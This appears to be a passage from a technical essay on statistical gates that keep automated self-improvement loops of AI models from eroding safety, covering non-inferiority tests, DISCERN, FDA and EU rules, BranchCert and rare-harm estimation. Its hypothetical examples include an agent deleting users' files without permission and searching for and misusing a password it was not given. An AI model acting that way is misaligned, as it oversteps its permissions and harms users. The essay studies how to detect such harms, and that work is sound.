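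Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference limits the total loss directly. Suppose the developer allows a total loss of 2 points from the reference, however many changes are made. At first the reference is also the incumbent, and if a harmless candidate differs from it on 2% of tasks, the test needs about 310 tasks for 80% power. Later versions differ from the reference on more tasks, and each loss uses up some of the allowance. If the incumbent has already lost 1.5 points and differs from the reference on 10% of tasks, the test needs about 25,000 tasks to accept another harmless change with the same power. Once the allowance is gone, the gate correctly rejects almost everything except changes that restore some safety.

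A fixed reference also helps expose earlier mistakes. If the gate wrongly accepts a large loss, later candidates inherit it and tend to fail the same comparison. The main weakness, which Feng and colleagues found, is that a fixed reference doesn't protect improvements made after it was set. A developer can move the reference forward to a version that has proved safer, much like the benchmarks in their second policy. Moving it to a version that is merely non-inferior would let the decline start again.

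A cumulative loss allowance divides the tolerated total among the changes, which requires far more tasks. Sharing 2 points equally among 200 changes gives each a margin of 0.01 points, and at 2% discordance each test would need over 12 million tasks. The developer could instead subtract from the allowance the largest loss that each accepted change's test did not rule out. With 5,000 tasks per test, a change with a measured effect of zero could still have reduced safety by up to 0.33 points, so the allowance would cover only six such changes. These deductions mostly reflect uncertainty, and they add up even if safety has not got worse. Comparing the latest version directly with the reference takes far fewer tasks. With 5,000 tasks, 10% discordance and no measured difference, this single comparison rules out a total loss of more than about 0.7 points, however many changes came in between.

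Comparing the candidate with all earlier approved versions gives the strongest protection, because it keeps the candidate within the margin of the safest version so far. Feng and colleagues run the comparisons in order, from the oldest version to the newest, and stop at the first failure, so each comparison can use the full error level. But the candidate has to pass them all, which reduces power. If the comparisons were independent and each had 80% power, a harmless candidate would pass two 64% of the time and ten only 11% of the time. The actual loss of power is smaller because the same candidate's results enter every comparison. The evaluator also has to run every old version on the new tasks. For a loop that accepts hundreds of changes, comparing each candidate with only the original and the safest version so far is a compromise that requires fewer evaluations.

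### Paying only for disagreements

Safety evaluations are often expensive because a person has to judge the answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces this cost. Two versions of a model that give the same answer must be equally right or wrong, so the developer can run both on unlabelled requests and pay for a judgement only where they disagree.

The DISCERN method has two stages. The first uses no labels. If errors count as 1 and correct answers as 0, the candidate's error rate can exceed the current version's by at most the share of requests on which the two versions disagree. Once a confidence sequence shows that this share is below the margin, DISCERN certifies the candidate as safe. Otherwise, the second stage labels a random sample of the disagreements and weights each one by one divided by its chance of selection. A second confidence sequence then tracks the difference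 in error rates. The candidate passes when the upper end of this sequence falls below the margin, and DISCERN raises an alarm when the lower end rises above zero.

An AI judge may choose which disagreements to label. A bad judge wastes labels but does not invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of selection and the choice doesn't depend on the true label. A team that labels only the answers users complained about would not meet these conditions.

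If the versions disagree on a share ρ of requests and the margin is ε, the number of labels needed grows roughly as ρ²/ε². A method that labels requests without first checking for disagreement needs about ρ/ε², which is ten times as many when ρ is 10%. Balachandran proves that no valid method can improve on these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

The main experiments used 715 pairs of classifiers for text, documents and images. With a margin of 1 point, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. For those audits with more disagreement, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every request. DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 audits in which the candidate was at least 2 points worse. The results were similar for 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on classification tasks.

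Two obstacles limit DISCERN's use for chatbot safety. Different versions rarely write identical answers to an open question, and Balachandran excludes judged free text from the guarantee. Average performance on ordinary traffic can also hide a serious failure. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a candidate that complied with all of them but otherwise matched the incumbent would disagree on at most 0.1% of traffic. With a 1-point margin, DISCERN would certify it without any labels. The developer would have to audit dangerous requests separately, with a separate margin, which the method allows.

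In a sequence of updates, Balachandran audits each update on fresh traffic and limits the chance of any false verdict with a shrinking error budget like the one described earlier. Balachandran concludes that this rules out bio-creep "in the family-wise sense", but the guarantee does not limit the total loss from correctly certified updates. In the earlier example, each of the 200 updates would be correctly certified as losing less than 0.5 points, and the system would still lose 10 points in total. Balachandran's results include small real regressions that the method certified because they were within the margin.

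A developer could fix this by auditing each candidate against a fixed reference. This would limit the total loss, but disagreement with the reference grows as changes accumulate, so the developer would soon be unable to certify candidates without labels. If disagreement rose from 1% to 10%, the theoretical rate implies that an audit would need 100 times as many labels. In the experiments, the number of labels grew in direct proportion to disagreement, which implies 10 times as many.

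### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA's 2019 proposal became the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

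The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The December 2024 edition, which describes the evidence in detail, recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. The plan should state the study design, performance measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests in advance. It should also explain how the manufacturer will determine the sample size, prevent a gain in sensitivity from causing an unacceptable loss of specificity, and avoid bias if it reuses test data. A separate assessment covers the cumulative impact of all the planned changes.

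These recommendations set no common margin, error rate or power. The manufacturer proposes them, and the FDA judges whether they suit the device. A plan could therefore require a proper non-inferiority test, but the wording doesn't guarantee it. One question in the guidance is how the manufacturer will evaluate "equivalent or improved performance", and a weak plan might rely only on finding no significant difference.

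Comparing each change with both the original and the latest version prevents a device from drifting far below its original performance, but it protects later improvements less. A device that gained 10 points after approval could lose them in small steps, each within the margin allowed against the latest version, without failing the comparison with the original.

If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not implement the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A retry is reasonable when a scanner was broken, but the plan should limit the number of retries.

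### Similarly safe models under the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, such as the risk that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models.

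Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider can skip some work, such as independent external evaluation for the risk in question, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the chapter's publication. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

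The new model has to meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", although the provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably materially increase the risk.

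The benchmark condition resembles a non-inferiority test in which lower scores are better, because the provider has to show that the new model is not more dangerous. Some tolerance for noise is unavoidable, because a model exactly as capable as the reference would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on all ten independent benchmarks. But if the provider tolerates any increase within the ordinary margin of error, the condition becomes the no-detected-harm rule, which is easy to pass with a small benchmark. With 200 questions and 10% discordance, the margin of error is more than 4 points, which is not negligible.

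Providers must also account for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which points towards the stricter rule. The most sensible reading is that uncertainty counts against the new model, so the provider must rule out an increase large enough to matter. The chapter gives no number for the margin, and its glossary mentions adequate sample sizes, statistical significance and power as possible ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but sets no minimum for any of them.

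The condition on safeguards requires less evidence. The provider only has to know of no difference that could foreseeably raise the risk, and a provider that tested the safeguards lightly would find few differences. The benchmarks would not show that a model has become more likely to help an attacker, because they measure what it can do. The safety margin applies here too, but its meaning is unclear when the comparison need not produce a number.

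| | FDA change control plan | EU "similarly safe" provision |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Original device and last modified version | One safe reference model |
| Requirement | Acceptance criteria stated in the plan | No material increase in risk, and capability scores no higher than the reference's |
| Tolerated difference | Proposed by the manufacturer, reviewed by the FDA | "Negligible margin of error", with an unspecified safety margin |
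| Error rate and power | Left to the plan's statistical analysis | No set values |
| If the requirement is not met | The manufacturer does not make the change | The provider completes the full assessment |

The EU provision also offers some protection against bio-creep. A model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed the full process, so on the natural reading it cannot serve as the next reference. The provider would then compare each new model with one it had fully assessed, and small increases in risk could not build up along a chain of exempted models. The text does not state this outright, and the exception for older models allows a reference that never went through the assessment at all.

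If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the skipped parts of the assessment. A research loop that kept 20 changes every two days, as Karpathy's did, would add about 1,800 more changes in that time.

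## Putting capability and safety into one stopping rule

A developer may want a candidate to show a real capability gain and also to pass a non-inferiority test on each of several safety measures. These tests need different amounts of evidence, so one may finish after 1,500 tasks while another needs 5,000. A *joint stopping rule* determines what the gate does in the meantime:

- The gate accepts the candidate once the capability test has shown a gain and every safety test has ruled out a loss as large as its margin.
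- The gate rejects the candidate as soon as any one of these requirements looks hopeless.
- Otherwise, testing continues. If the tasks or the computing budget run out first, the gate reports no decision and keeps the incumbent.

The gate should record "no decision" separately from a rejection, because a proposer that reads the history might otherwise treat the idea as a failure. If the tests are anytime-valid, the developer can resume the undecided ones later.

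### Why each test keeps its full error level

The joint rule accepts a candidate only if it passes all six tests, so each test can run at the 5% level without a correction for multiple testing. Suppose a candidate truly loses more than the margin on one safety measure. The gate can accept it only if that measure's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other five tests can only lower this chance. A correction would be needed if one pass were enough for acceptance, because a worthless candidate would then have six chances to pass and would get through about 26% of the time if the tests were independent.

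Statisticians call this the *intersection-union* argument. Berger's *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* applies it to manufactured products that have to meet several standards. The inspector tests each property separately and accepts the product only if all pass. Berger showed that this method holds the risk of accepting a bad product to exactly the chosen level.

Each safety test has to be strict enough on its own, even if a candidate must also pass a capability test. A candidate that meets neither of two independent requirements would pass both 5% tests only once in 400 attempts, and relaxing each test to 22% would bring that chance back up to 5%. But the most important candidate to stop is one with a large capability gain and a serious safety loss, and it would then pass the capability test almost every time and the safety test up to 22% of the time.

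This argument applies to the tests of a single candidate. A run that tests many candidates still needs an error budget across them, but every test of a candidate can use the full error level budgeted for that decision.

### The loss of power

Each additional test is another chance to reject a good candidate. The FDA gives the same warning about drug trials that must succeed on two or more measures. Such trials are less likely to produce a false claim of benefit but may be more likely to miss a real one.

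If six independent tests each have 80% power, a candidate that meets every requirement passes all of them only 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time. For 80% power overall, each test needs about 96% power, because 0.963⁶ ≈ 0.8. This raises the number of tasks per test by 91%. A capability test for a 1-point gain at 10% discordance then needs about 11,800 tasks instead of 6,200, and a safety test with a 0.5-point margin at 2% discordance needs about 9,500 instead of 4,900. A developer who also divided the 5% significance level among the six tests would need nearly 50% more tasks on top of that.

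The next table gives the chance of acceptance with one capability test and five independent safety tests of these sizes.

| Candidate's true effect | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Gains 1 point, safety unchanged | 80% |
| Gains 1 point, loses 0.1 points on every safety measure | 47% |
| Gains 1 point, loses 0.5 points on one safety measure | 4% |
| Gains 5 points, loses 0.5 points on one safety measure | 4% |
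| No gain, safety unchanged | 4% |

A larger capability gain barely increases the chance that the rule accepts a candidate that fails a safety requirement. The rule also rejects about half of the candidates with small losses on every measure, even though each loss is well within its margin. It accepts the rest, so these losses can accumulate over many changes.

### Guardrail measures at Spotify

Spotify uses the intersection-union argument to decide which product changes to release. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) distinguishes *success metrics*, which a change should improve, from *guardrail metrics*, which must not fall by more than a set margin. For example, a change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail. Spotify releases a change only if it shows a significant gain on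 at least one success metric and passes a non-inferiority test on every guardrail.

One success is enough, so the company divides the 5% level among the success metrics. Each guardrail test keeps the full 5%. The power correction depends instead on the number of guardrails, G. To keep the probability that the whole decision misses a good change to at most β, each test's probability of missing its own target must be at most β/(G + 1). With five guardrails and a β of 20%, each test needs 96.7% power. This is slightly more than the 96.3% calculated above because the formula also covers tests that are not independent.

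Schultzberg and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments for each of several designs, with five success metrics and five guardrails. When a change met every requirement and the metrics were independent, a design with no corrections led to its release 26% of the time. Correcting only the significance levels raised this to 32%, and the full correction raised it to 86%. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the three rates were 62%, 76% and 95%. The full correction therefore requires more data than necessary when metrics are correlated, but developers rarely know in advance how strongly their safety metrics will be correlated.

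Spotify's complete rule also blocks a release if any metric shows a significant deterioration or if a check on the experiment itself fails. The deterioration test is the no-detected-harm rule from the previous section. Schultzberg and colleagues use it because it doesn't require choosing a margin, but they acknowledge that passing it is not evidence that harm is absent. It is still a useful addition to a guardrail because a large experiment can detect a real drop that an overly generous margin would allow. One check on the experiment is whether the two groups of users have the expected sizes. A gate for AI models could similarly check whether both versions completed the same tasks, because a candidate that crashes on hard safety tests may appear to have passed them.

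Schultzberg and colleagues also find that teams hesitate to include guardrails that would require too large an experiment. If those teams still use the omitted metrics to decide on a release, the test does not control the resulting errors.

### When capability finishes first

The simplest faulty way to combine the two kinds of test is to stop the gate when the capability test finishes and then judge safety from whatever safety data it has collected. The following run shows the problem.

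The capability test stakes a fifth of its wealth on each discordant pair, as in the earlier betting tests. The safety test has a margin of 0.5 points and scores each response as safe (1) or unsafe (0). After every task, it multiplies its wealth by

1 + 0.2 × (candidate's score − incumbent's score + 0.005).

If the true loss is exactly 0.5 points, the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. Wealth grows by 20.1% when only the candidate responds safely and shrinks by 19.9% when only the incumbent does. When both score the same, it grows by 0.1%. Agreement counts as evidence because two versions that rarely differ cannot have very different averages. Each test passes when its wealth reaches 20, and the gate stops without accepting the change if either test's wealth falls to 0.05.

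After 1,500 tasks of each kind, the candidate has won 90 discordant capability pairs and lost 60. This brings the capability wealth to 20.5, so the candidate passes the capability test. On 13 of the safety tasks only the candidate responded safely, and on 17 only the incumbent did. The safety wealth is 1.1, close to its starting value.

These 1,500 safety tasks are too few to rule out a 0.5-point loss. Even with no measured difference, the true loss could be as large as 0.6 points. A gate that stopped here might still report no significant harm, because if the two models were equally safe, a split at least that unfavourable to the candidate would occur 29% of the time. The joint rule stops running capability tasks and continues with safety tasks alone. The table shows two ways the run could continue. Each split gives the number of tasks on which only the candidate responded safely, then the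 number on which only the incumbent did.

| Safety tasks so far | Split if safety is unchanged | Wealth | Split if the true loss is 1 point | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 13 to 17 | 1.1 | 13 to 17 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 29 to 31 | 3.9 | 21 to 39 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 39 to 41 | 7.1 | 26 to 54 | 0.04, reject |
| 5,100 | 51 to 51 | 20.5, accept | | |

The two candidates looked identical when the capability test finished. The gate needed another 2,500 safety tasks to reject the harmful one and 3,600 to accept the harmless one. It did not have to run more capability tasks, because a pass in an anytime-valid test remains valid regardless of later results.

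Letting capability determine the stopping time also gives the least safety testing to the candidates with the largest gains. A candidate that wins 75% of discordant pairs passes the capability test after about 370 tasks. Even if it shows no measured difference on 370 safety tasks, its true safety loss could be 1.2 points. A large capability gain is, if anything, a reason to test safety more thoroughly.

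*Flexible Bivariate Phase II Clinical Trial Design Incorporating Toxicity and Response* (2013) describes a cancer trial in which researchers can monitor toxicity and the treatment's effect on different schedules. In its example, they check toxicity at four equally spaced times.

### Why a combined score is not enough

A weighted sum of capability and safety scores would need only one test, but it lets capability gains offset safety losses. If a benchmark has nine capability tasks for every safety task and weights all tasks equally, a 2-point capability gain cancels an 18-point safety loss. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, make the general point that a gain on a mixture of tasks does not ensure that performance holds up in each group. Giving safety more weight increases the capability gain needed to offset a given safety loss, but a large enough gain can still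 offset it.

Combining the evidence instead of the scores can have the same effect. Multiplying a capability wealth of 400 by a safety wealth of 0.05 gives 20, even though the safety data point strongly towards harm. The product tests only whether the candidate fails every requirement. The joint rule should use the smallest wealth among the tests. If the candidate fails at least one requirement, the test for that requirement has an expected wealth of at most 1. The smallest wealth cannot exceed that test's wealth, so its expected value is also at most 1.

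Companies that run A/B tests often combine several metrics into an *overall evaluation criterion*. Schultzberg and colleagues object that developing a good one requires long research and broad agreement within the company, and that it usually leaves out metrics that only have to avoid getting worse.

Clinical trials have long treated effectiveness and safety as separate outcomes. In *Group sequential tests for bivariate response*, Jennison and Turnbull (1993) developed tests with repeated checks that use both outcomes jointly instead of a single summary. A researcher could use them to check that a new treatment matches the standard one in both effectiveness and safety. For small early trials without a comparison group, Bryant and Day (1995) proposed a design that stops the trial if the treatment looks either ineffective or too toxic.

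Some trade-offs are legitimate, particularly in cancer treatment, where a patient may accept more side effects for a better chance of recovery. Thall and Cheng (1999), in *Treatment Comparisons Based on Two-Dimensional Safety and Efficacy Alternatives in Oncology Trials*, ask doctors to state in advance which trade-offs they would accept. In one trial of a higher chemotherapy dose, the standard dose shrank tumours substantially in 20% of patients and caused life-threatening toxicity in 5%. The doctor named three acceptable results for the higher dose:

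| Patients with substantial tumour shrinkage | Patients with life-threatening toxicity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 35% | 5% |

This design needed 226 patients. When the doctor lowered the third target for tumour shrinkage from 35% to 30%, the number rose to 486. Thall and Cheng report that cancer specialists often set lower limits on effectiveness, safety or both that no gain on the other measure can override.

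However, their test limits false acceptances to 5% only for treatments that are no better than the standard in either respect. The limit does not cover a drug that shrinks many more tumours but is more toxic than the doctor would accept. That drug is like the capable but unsafe candidate that an AI gate has to reject, so a developer who allows trade-offs should still run a separate test against an absolute safety limit.

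### Setting different limits for different mistakes

A safety regression can do much more damage than a useless change, so the developer has little reason to allow both errors at the same rate. Under the intersection-union argument, the developer can set a separate level for each test. With a capability test at 20% and a safety test at 0.5%, the gate accepts at most one in five candidates that have no gain and at most one in 200 of those with a safety loss beyond the margin.

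At 80% power per test, the capability test from the earlier example would then need about 2,800 tasks instead of 6,200, and the safety test about 9,300 instead of 4,900. The total rises by about 9%, while the chance of accepting a harmful change falls tenfold.

The same reasoning applies to the error budget for a whole run. Rules that control the false discovery rate relax later tests after each acceptance. If capability and safety share such a budget, a series of real capability gains makes the next safety test easier to pass, even though those gains are no evidence about safety. The developer could instead use a false-discovery budget for capability and a separate familywise budget for safety. The safety budget then limits the probability of ever accepting a candidate with a safety loss beyond its margin, however many safety measures there are.

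This protection requires many more evaluation tasks per candidate in a long search. Under the shrinking δ/[k(k + 1)] schedule with a δ of 5%, the 1,000th candidate would need about 30,000 tasks on each safety measure for 80% power per test.

### Deciding when a candidate is hopeless

The main risk of early rejection is discarding good candidates. Suppose the gate has six independent tests, each with 96% power, and checks them once, when half the tasks are complete. It rejects the candidate if any test's one-sided p-value is above a chosen limit. The table gives the chance of rejection at that check.

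| Reject if any p-value exceeds | Candidate that meets every requirement | Candidate with no gain and unchanged safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 20% |

A limit of 0.2 stops most useless candidates early but also stops too many good ones. A limit of 0.5 still stops about half of the useless ones and reduces power only slightly.

Schüler, Kieser and Rauch (2017), in *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints*, studied how to set the limits for stopping a clinical trial early because of poor results. One of their designs requires the new treatment to be more effective and no more than slightly less safe. The trial ends early in success only if both tests pass at the same check, and it ends in failure if either result is poor enough. They recommend capping the loss of power and the chance of stopping a good treatment,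 then choosing the limit that stops poor treatments most often within those caps.

Schüler and colleagues distinguish *binding* limits, which researchers must obey, from *non-binding* ones, which they may override. A binding limit lets researchers make the tests for success slightly easier to pass without exceeding the error level. But that error level is no longer guaranteed if somebody continues a trial that should have stopped. An AI developer can have software enforce the limit, but it is still safer not to relax the tests.

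In another of their designs, the safety measure can stop the trial but does not have to pass a test for the trial to succeed. This may suit a measure that researchers watch only for clear signs of trouble, but a successful trial then doesn't show that the treatment is safe.

Testing capability first can also avoid most safety evaluations, because most proposals in a mature search have no real capability gain. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, about 50 passed the capability test, so only those would have needed the safety tests.

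### BranchCert

An automated loop often proposes several candidates at once. Testing each one separately requires either rerunning the incumbent for every comparison or keeping track of shared results. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BranchCert, which decides on a whole batch and stops testing once there is enough evidence.

The developer divides a fixed list of tasks into *required* and *control* groups. To qualify, a candidate must achieve a minimum gain over the incumbent in every required group and lose no more than a set amount in every control group. BranchCert returns one of three verdicts. ACCEPT identifies a qualifying candidate, NONE BETTER means no candidate qualifies, and UNDECIDED means the budget ran out, in which case the incumbent stays.

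BranchCert draws a random order for the tasks in each group, and every candidate answers them in that order. The incumbent answers a task only once, and BranchCert reuses that score in the comparison with every candidate. After each answer, BranchCert uses bets like those described earlier to calculate upper and lower limits on the candidate's plausible final total in each group. It drops a candidate once the upper limit falls below the requirement in any group, and accepts a candidate once the lower limits meet the requirements in every group.

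Half of the error allowance α covers wrong acceptances. BranchCert divides this half among the candidates but not among the task groups, because accepting a candidate that does not qualify requires an error in the particular group it fails. The other half covers wrong NONE BETTER verdicts. BranchCert divides it among the groups but not among the candidates, because such a verdict is wrong only if it excludes a candidate that qualifies, which requires an error in one of that candidate's groups.

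A second version also uses scores from earlier rounds. It predicts each candidate's result on every task, mainly from how often earlier programs solved it, and bets only on the difference between the actual result and the prediction. A poor prediction makes the test slower but does not invalidate it, as long as BranchCert finalizes the prediction before drawing the random order.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on six loops in which the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt. Each loop had eight rounds of eight candidates each. A candidate had to solve at least 30 more of 1,500 maths problems than the incumbent and lose no more than 30 of 1,500 general-knowledge questions. Scoring the incumbent and all eight candidates on every task would have taken 27,000 runs per round.

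The second version needed 19.4% of those runs on average, or about 5,200. The version that didn't use earlier scores needed 23.2%, and a method based on worst-case assumptions about every unseen score needed 39.9%. Wang and colleagues replayed each round in eight random orders, and all 384 verdicts matched those from the full table of scores. No candidate qualified in 41 of the 48 rounds, so the average mostly reflects how many runs it takes to reject a whole batch.

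They then compared each loop's first and last prompts on new tasks. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on maths, with a standard error of 1.9, and by 0.4 points on general knowledge. One loop gained 13.8 points on maths, and the other five averaged about 3.

Acceptance rules that used very small samples did much worse. Wang and colleagues adapted the rule in GEPA, a method for improving prompts, to also check a few control tasks. With three tasks of each kind, the adapted rule accepted a candidate in 58% of replays when that candidate did not qualify. In separate loops that used this rule, 18 of 22 accepted edits failed the requirements, and maths accuracy ended slightly lower than it began.

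With the same number of runs, BranchCert also completed 12 rounds to full evaluation's four, and it finished 5.9 points ahead on maths. This advantage is uncertain because it comes from three repetitions, and twice its standard error is 5.8 points.

BranchCert accepts any candidate that qualifies, not necessarily the best one. *Designing multi‐arm multi‐stage clinical trials using a risk–benefit criterion for treatment selection* describes a trial design that instead selects, at its first check, the treatment with the best combination of safety and effectiveness among those that meet a minimum safety requirement.

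Wang and colleagues measured only task success both in these loops and in their other experiments on public benchmarks, software repair and tool use. A developer could use dangerous requests as the control group, but the 2-point margin would let a candidate comply with 30 more requests out of 1,500. Stricter safety margins would probably reduce the savings. In experiments with closely matched candidates, BranchCert saved 57% compared with the worst-case method when the requirements averaged 10 points, but only 9% when they averaged 2 points.

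The guarantee also covers only the listed tasks and one recorded answer to each. When Wang and colleagues regenerated answers with the same settings and no deliberate randomness, about 6% of the scores changed. One safe answer to a dangerous request may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would respond to repeated attempts.

### The Two-Gate rule and its ceiling

Many self-improving agents study their failures and edit their harness to fix them. These edits can break tasks the agents already solve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with separate requirements for failed and solved tasks.

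Let Z be the share of tasks the current agent fails. L is how much the change on those tasks adds to the overall score, and D is the average size of the change on solved tasks, counting rises and falls alike. In the worst case, every change on the solved tasks is a loss, so

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

The *Two-Gate rule* accepts an edit if the measured L is at least τ and the measured D is at most δ. The developer has to set τ high enough to cover the largest allowed loss and the measurement errors:

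τ > ε_L + (1 − Z + ε_Z) × (δ + ε_D),

where each ε is the largest likely error in the corresponding measurement. Suppose an agent fails 30% of tasks, δ is 4 points and each error is at most 1 point. Then τ must exceed 1 + 0.71 × 5 = 4.55 points, so the edit has to fix about 15% of the earlier failures.

A good agent may not have enough failures left to meet this requirement. Cai and colleagues prove that the rule can accept no further edits once the agent's expected score reaches

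1 − (1 − Z) × δ − ε,

where ε is the combined measurement error. If every task is simply right or wrong, 1 − Z equals the agent's score, and the ceiling becomes (1 − ε)/(1 + δ). With a δ of 5 points and perfect measurement, it is 95.2%. A combined error of 5 points lowers it to 90.5%.

The ceiling comes from the acceptance rule, not from a limit on how good the agent can become. The Two-Gate rule counts the full allowed loss against every edit, even one that did no harm. Cai and colleagues therefore propose the *Measured-margin rule*, which subtracts only the measured losses plus an allowance for error. It can accept some edits above the original ceiling. But smaller remaining gains require more precise measurements, and in the worst case the number of runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one.

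Cai and colleagues illustrated the theory with DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three methods of proposing edits produced 288 candidates. In an audit on separate tasks, about a third of the candidates appeared to add at least 5 points by fixing failures while changing the solved tasks by no more than 50 points on average. The original validation, which used 48 tasks for each group of candidates, accepted only two.

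One edit, for example, was rejected even though its measured contribution from fixed failures was 14.6 points, because the lower confidence limit was 3.8, below the required 5. Later runs on the audit tasks raised that limit to 5.5, showing that a real improvement had failed because the first sample was too small.

The thresholds in this experiment also differ from those the theory requires. By the paper's formula, a 5-point contribution outweighs a possible 50-point change on solved tasks only if the agent fails more than 90% of tasks. So the experiment illustrates how validation can miss good edits, but it does not show that edits meeting these thresholds improve the agent overall.

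It also measured only programming success, so neither BranchCert nor the Two-Gate rule has evidence from safety evaluations. The Two-Gate rule has a further problem as a safety gate, because it is designed to raise the overall score and lets gains offset losses up to a limit. Suppose an agent's 1,000 solved tasks include 20 dangerous requests that it refuses. An edit that made the agent comply with all 20 would lower its average score on the solved tasks by only 2 points, well within a δ of 4 points. If the edit also fixed enough tasks that the agent had previously failed, the gate could accept it.

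The developer would need a separate requirement for the dangerous requests. Cai and colleagues extend their theory to groups of tasks, but note that applying it to a limited sample requires further guarantees. Twenty requests would be too few anyway, because a candidate that refused all 20 could still comply with up to 14% of similar requests, at 95% confidence.

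## Rare, delayed and unlisted harms

The joint rule in the previous section suits harms that appear often enough to measure on a few thousand tasks, but some serious harms are far rarer. If an agent deletes a user's files without permission in one run out of 10,000, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would include no such deletions 90% of the time. A service that handles a million runs a day would have about 100 of them daily.

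### How many runs it takes

If a harm occurs with probability p in each independent run, the chance that n runs are all clean is about e^(−np). To rule out p with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs with no harmful ones. A plan that tolerates one harmful run needs about 47,000. A version with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would still fail the 30,000-run test 26% of the time.

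Comparing two versions takes many more runs. To detect a doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, at the 5% level and with 80% power, the developer needs

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 185,000 runs of each version.

In a sample of that size, the incumbent would cause harm about 19 times and the candidate about 37 times. Pairing could reduce the required sample size to about 62,000 if the same tasks triggered the harm every time, but would barely reduce it if the harm occurred at random.

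The evaluator also has to be very accurate. If an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, it will raise 185 false alarms per version, about ten times the number of real harms from the incumbent. People can check a few hundred flagged runs by hand, but they can't check the other 184,800 for harms the judge missed.

### Estimating a rare harm from more frequent events

Sometimes the developer knows what triggers the harm and can test under that condition. For example, an agent might delete files only when the disk is nearly full. If 1 run in 100 has a nearly full disk, and the agent deletes files in 1 in 100 of those runs, then about 300 clean runs with a nearly full disk provide the same assurance as 30,000 clean ordinary runs. This holds only if nothing else triggers the harm.

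When a harm takes several steps, the developer can also save runs by estimating the rate of each step separately. Suppose the agent searches for a password it was not given in 1 of every 100 runs, and misuses the password in 1 of every 100 of those cases. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the developer would find about 100 password searches. Restarting the agent 10,000 times from those points would produce about 100 cases of misuse. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14% of the estimate. Counting the harm directly with the same precision would take about 500,000 runs.

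The calculation assumes that every route to the harm passes through the first step. It also treats the restarts as independent, so the estimate is less precise than it looks if most of the misuse comes from two or three of the 100 starting points.

The developer can calculate the probability that a language model will give a specific harmful answer without waiting for the model to write it, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose one prompt in 100 gives the harmful answer a probability above 1 in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 gives it a probability above 1 in 100,000. If prompts continue to become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in probability, about one prompt in a million will produce the harmful answer at least 1% of the time. The developer can predict this from a few thousand prompts, but only by assuming that the pattern continues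 far beyond the data and that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Future prompts would no longer resemble the tested ones if a working attack spread among users.

These estimates can become wrong in a loop that keeps changing the system, because a change can alter how often harm follows the frequent signal. A new prompt might halve the number of password searches but make misuse four times as likely after each one. The signal would improve while the harm rate doubled, so the developer has to measure both the search rate and the rate of misuse per search again for the new version.

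### Testing after every 50 accepted changes

Doing 185,000 safety runs for every small edit is impractical. The developer can instead give every candidate a short safety check and do the full test after every 50 accepted changes, comparing the current version with a fixed reference on the rare harm. The short check could be the earlier comparison with a 2-point limit on total loss from the fixed reference, which needs about 310 tasks at first.

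The table compares the cost of this plan with the cost of running the expensive test on every accepted change. The reference needs another 185,000 runs, but the developer can reuse those results as long as the tasks and the judge stay the same.

| | Test every accepted change | Test after every 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of new versions, per 50 changes | 9.25 million | 185,000 |
| Runs per accepted change | 185,000 | 3,700 |
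| Later changes accepted before the test of a regression | 0 | 24.5 on average, 49 at most |

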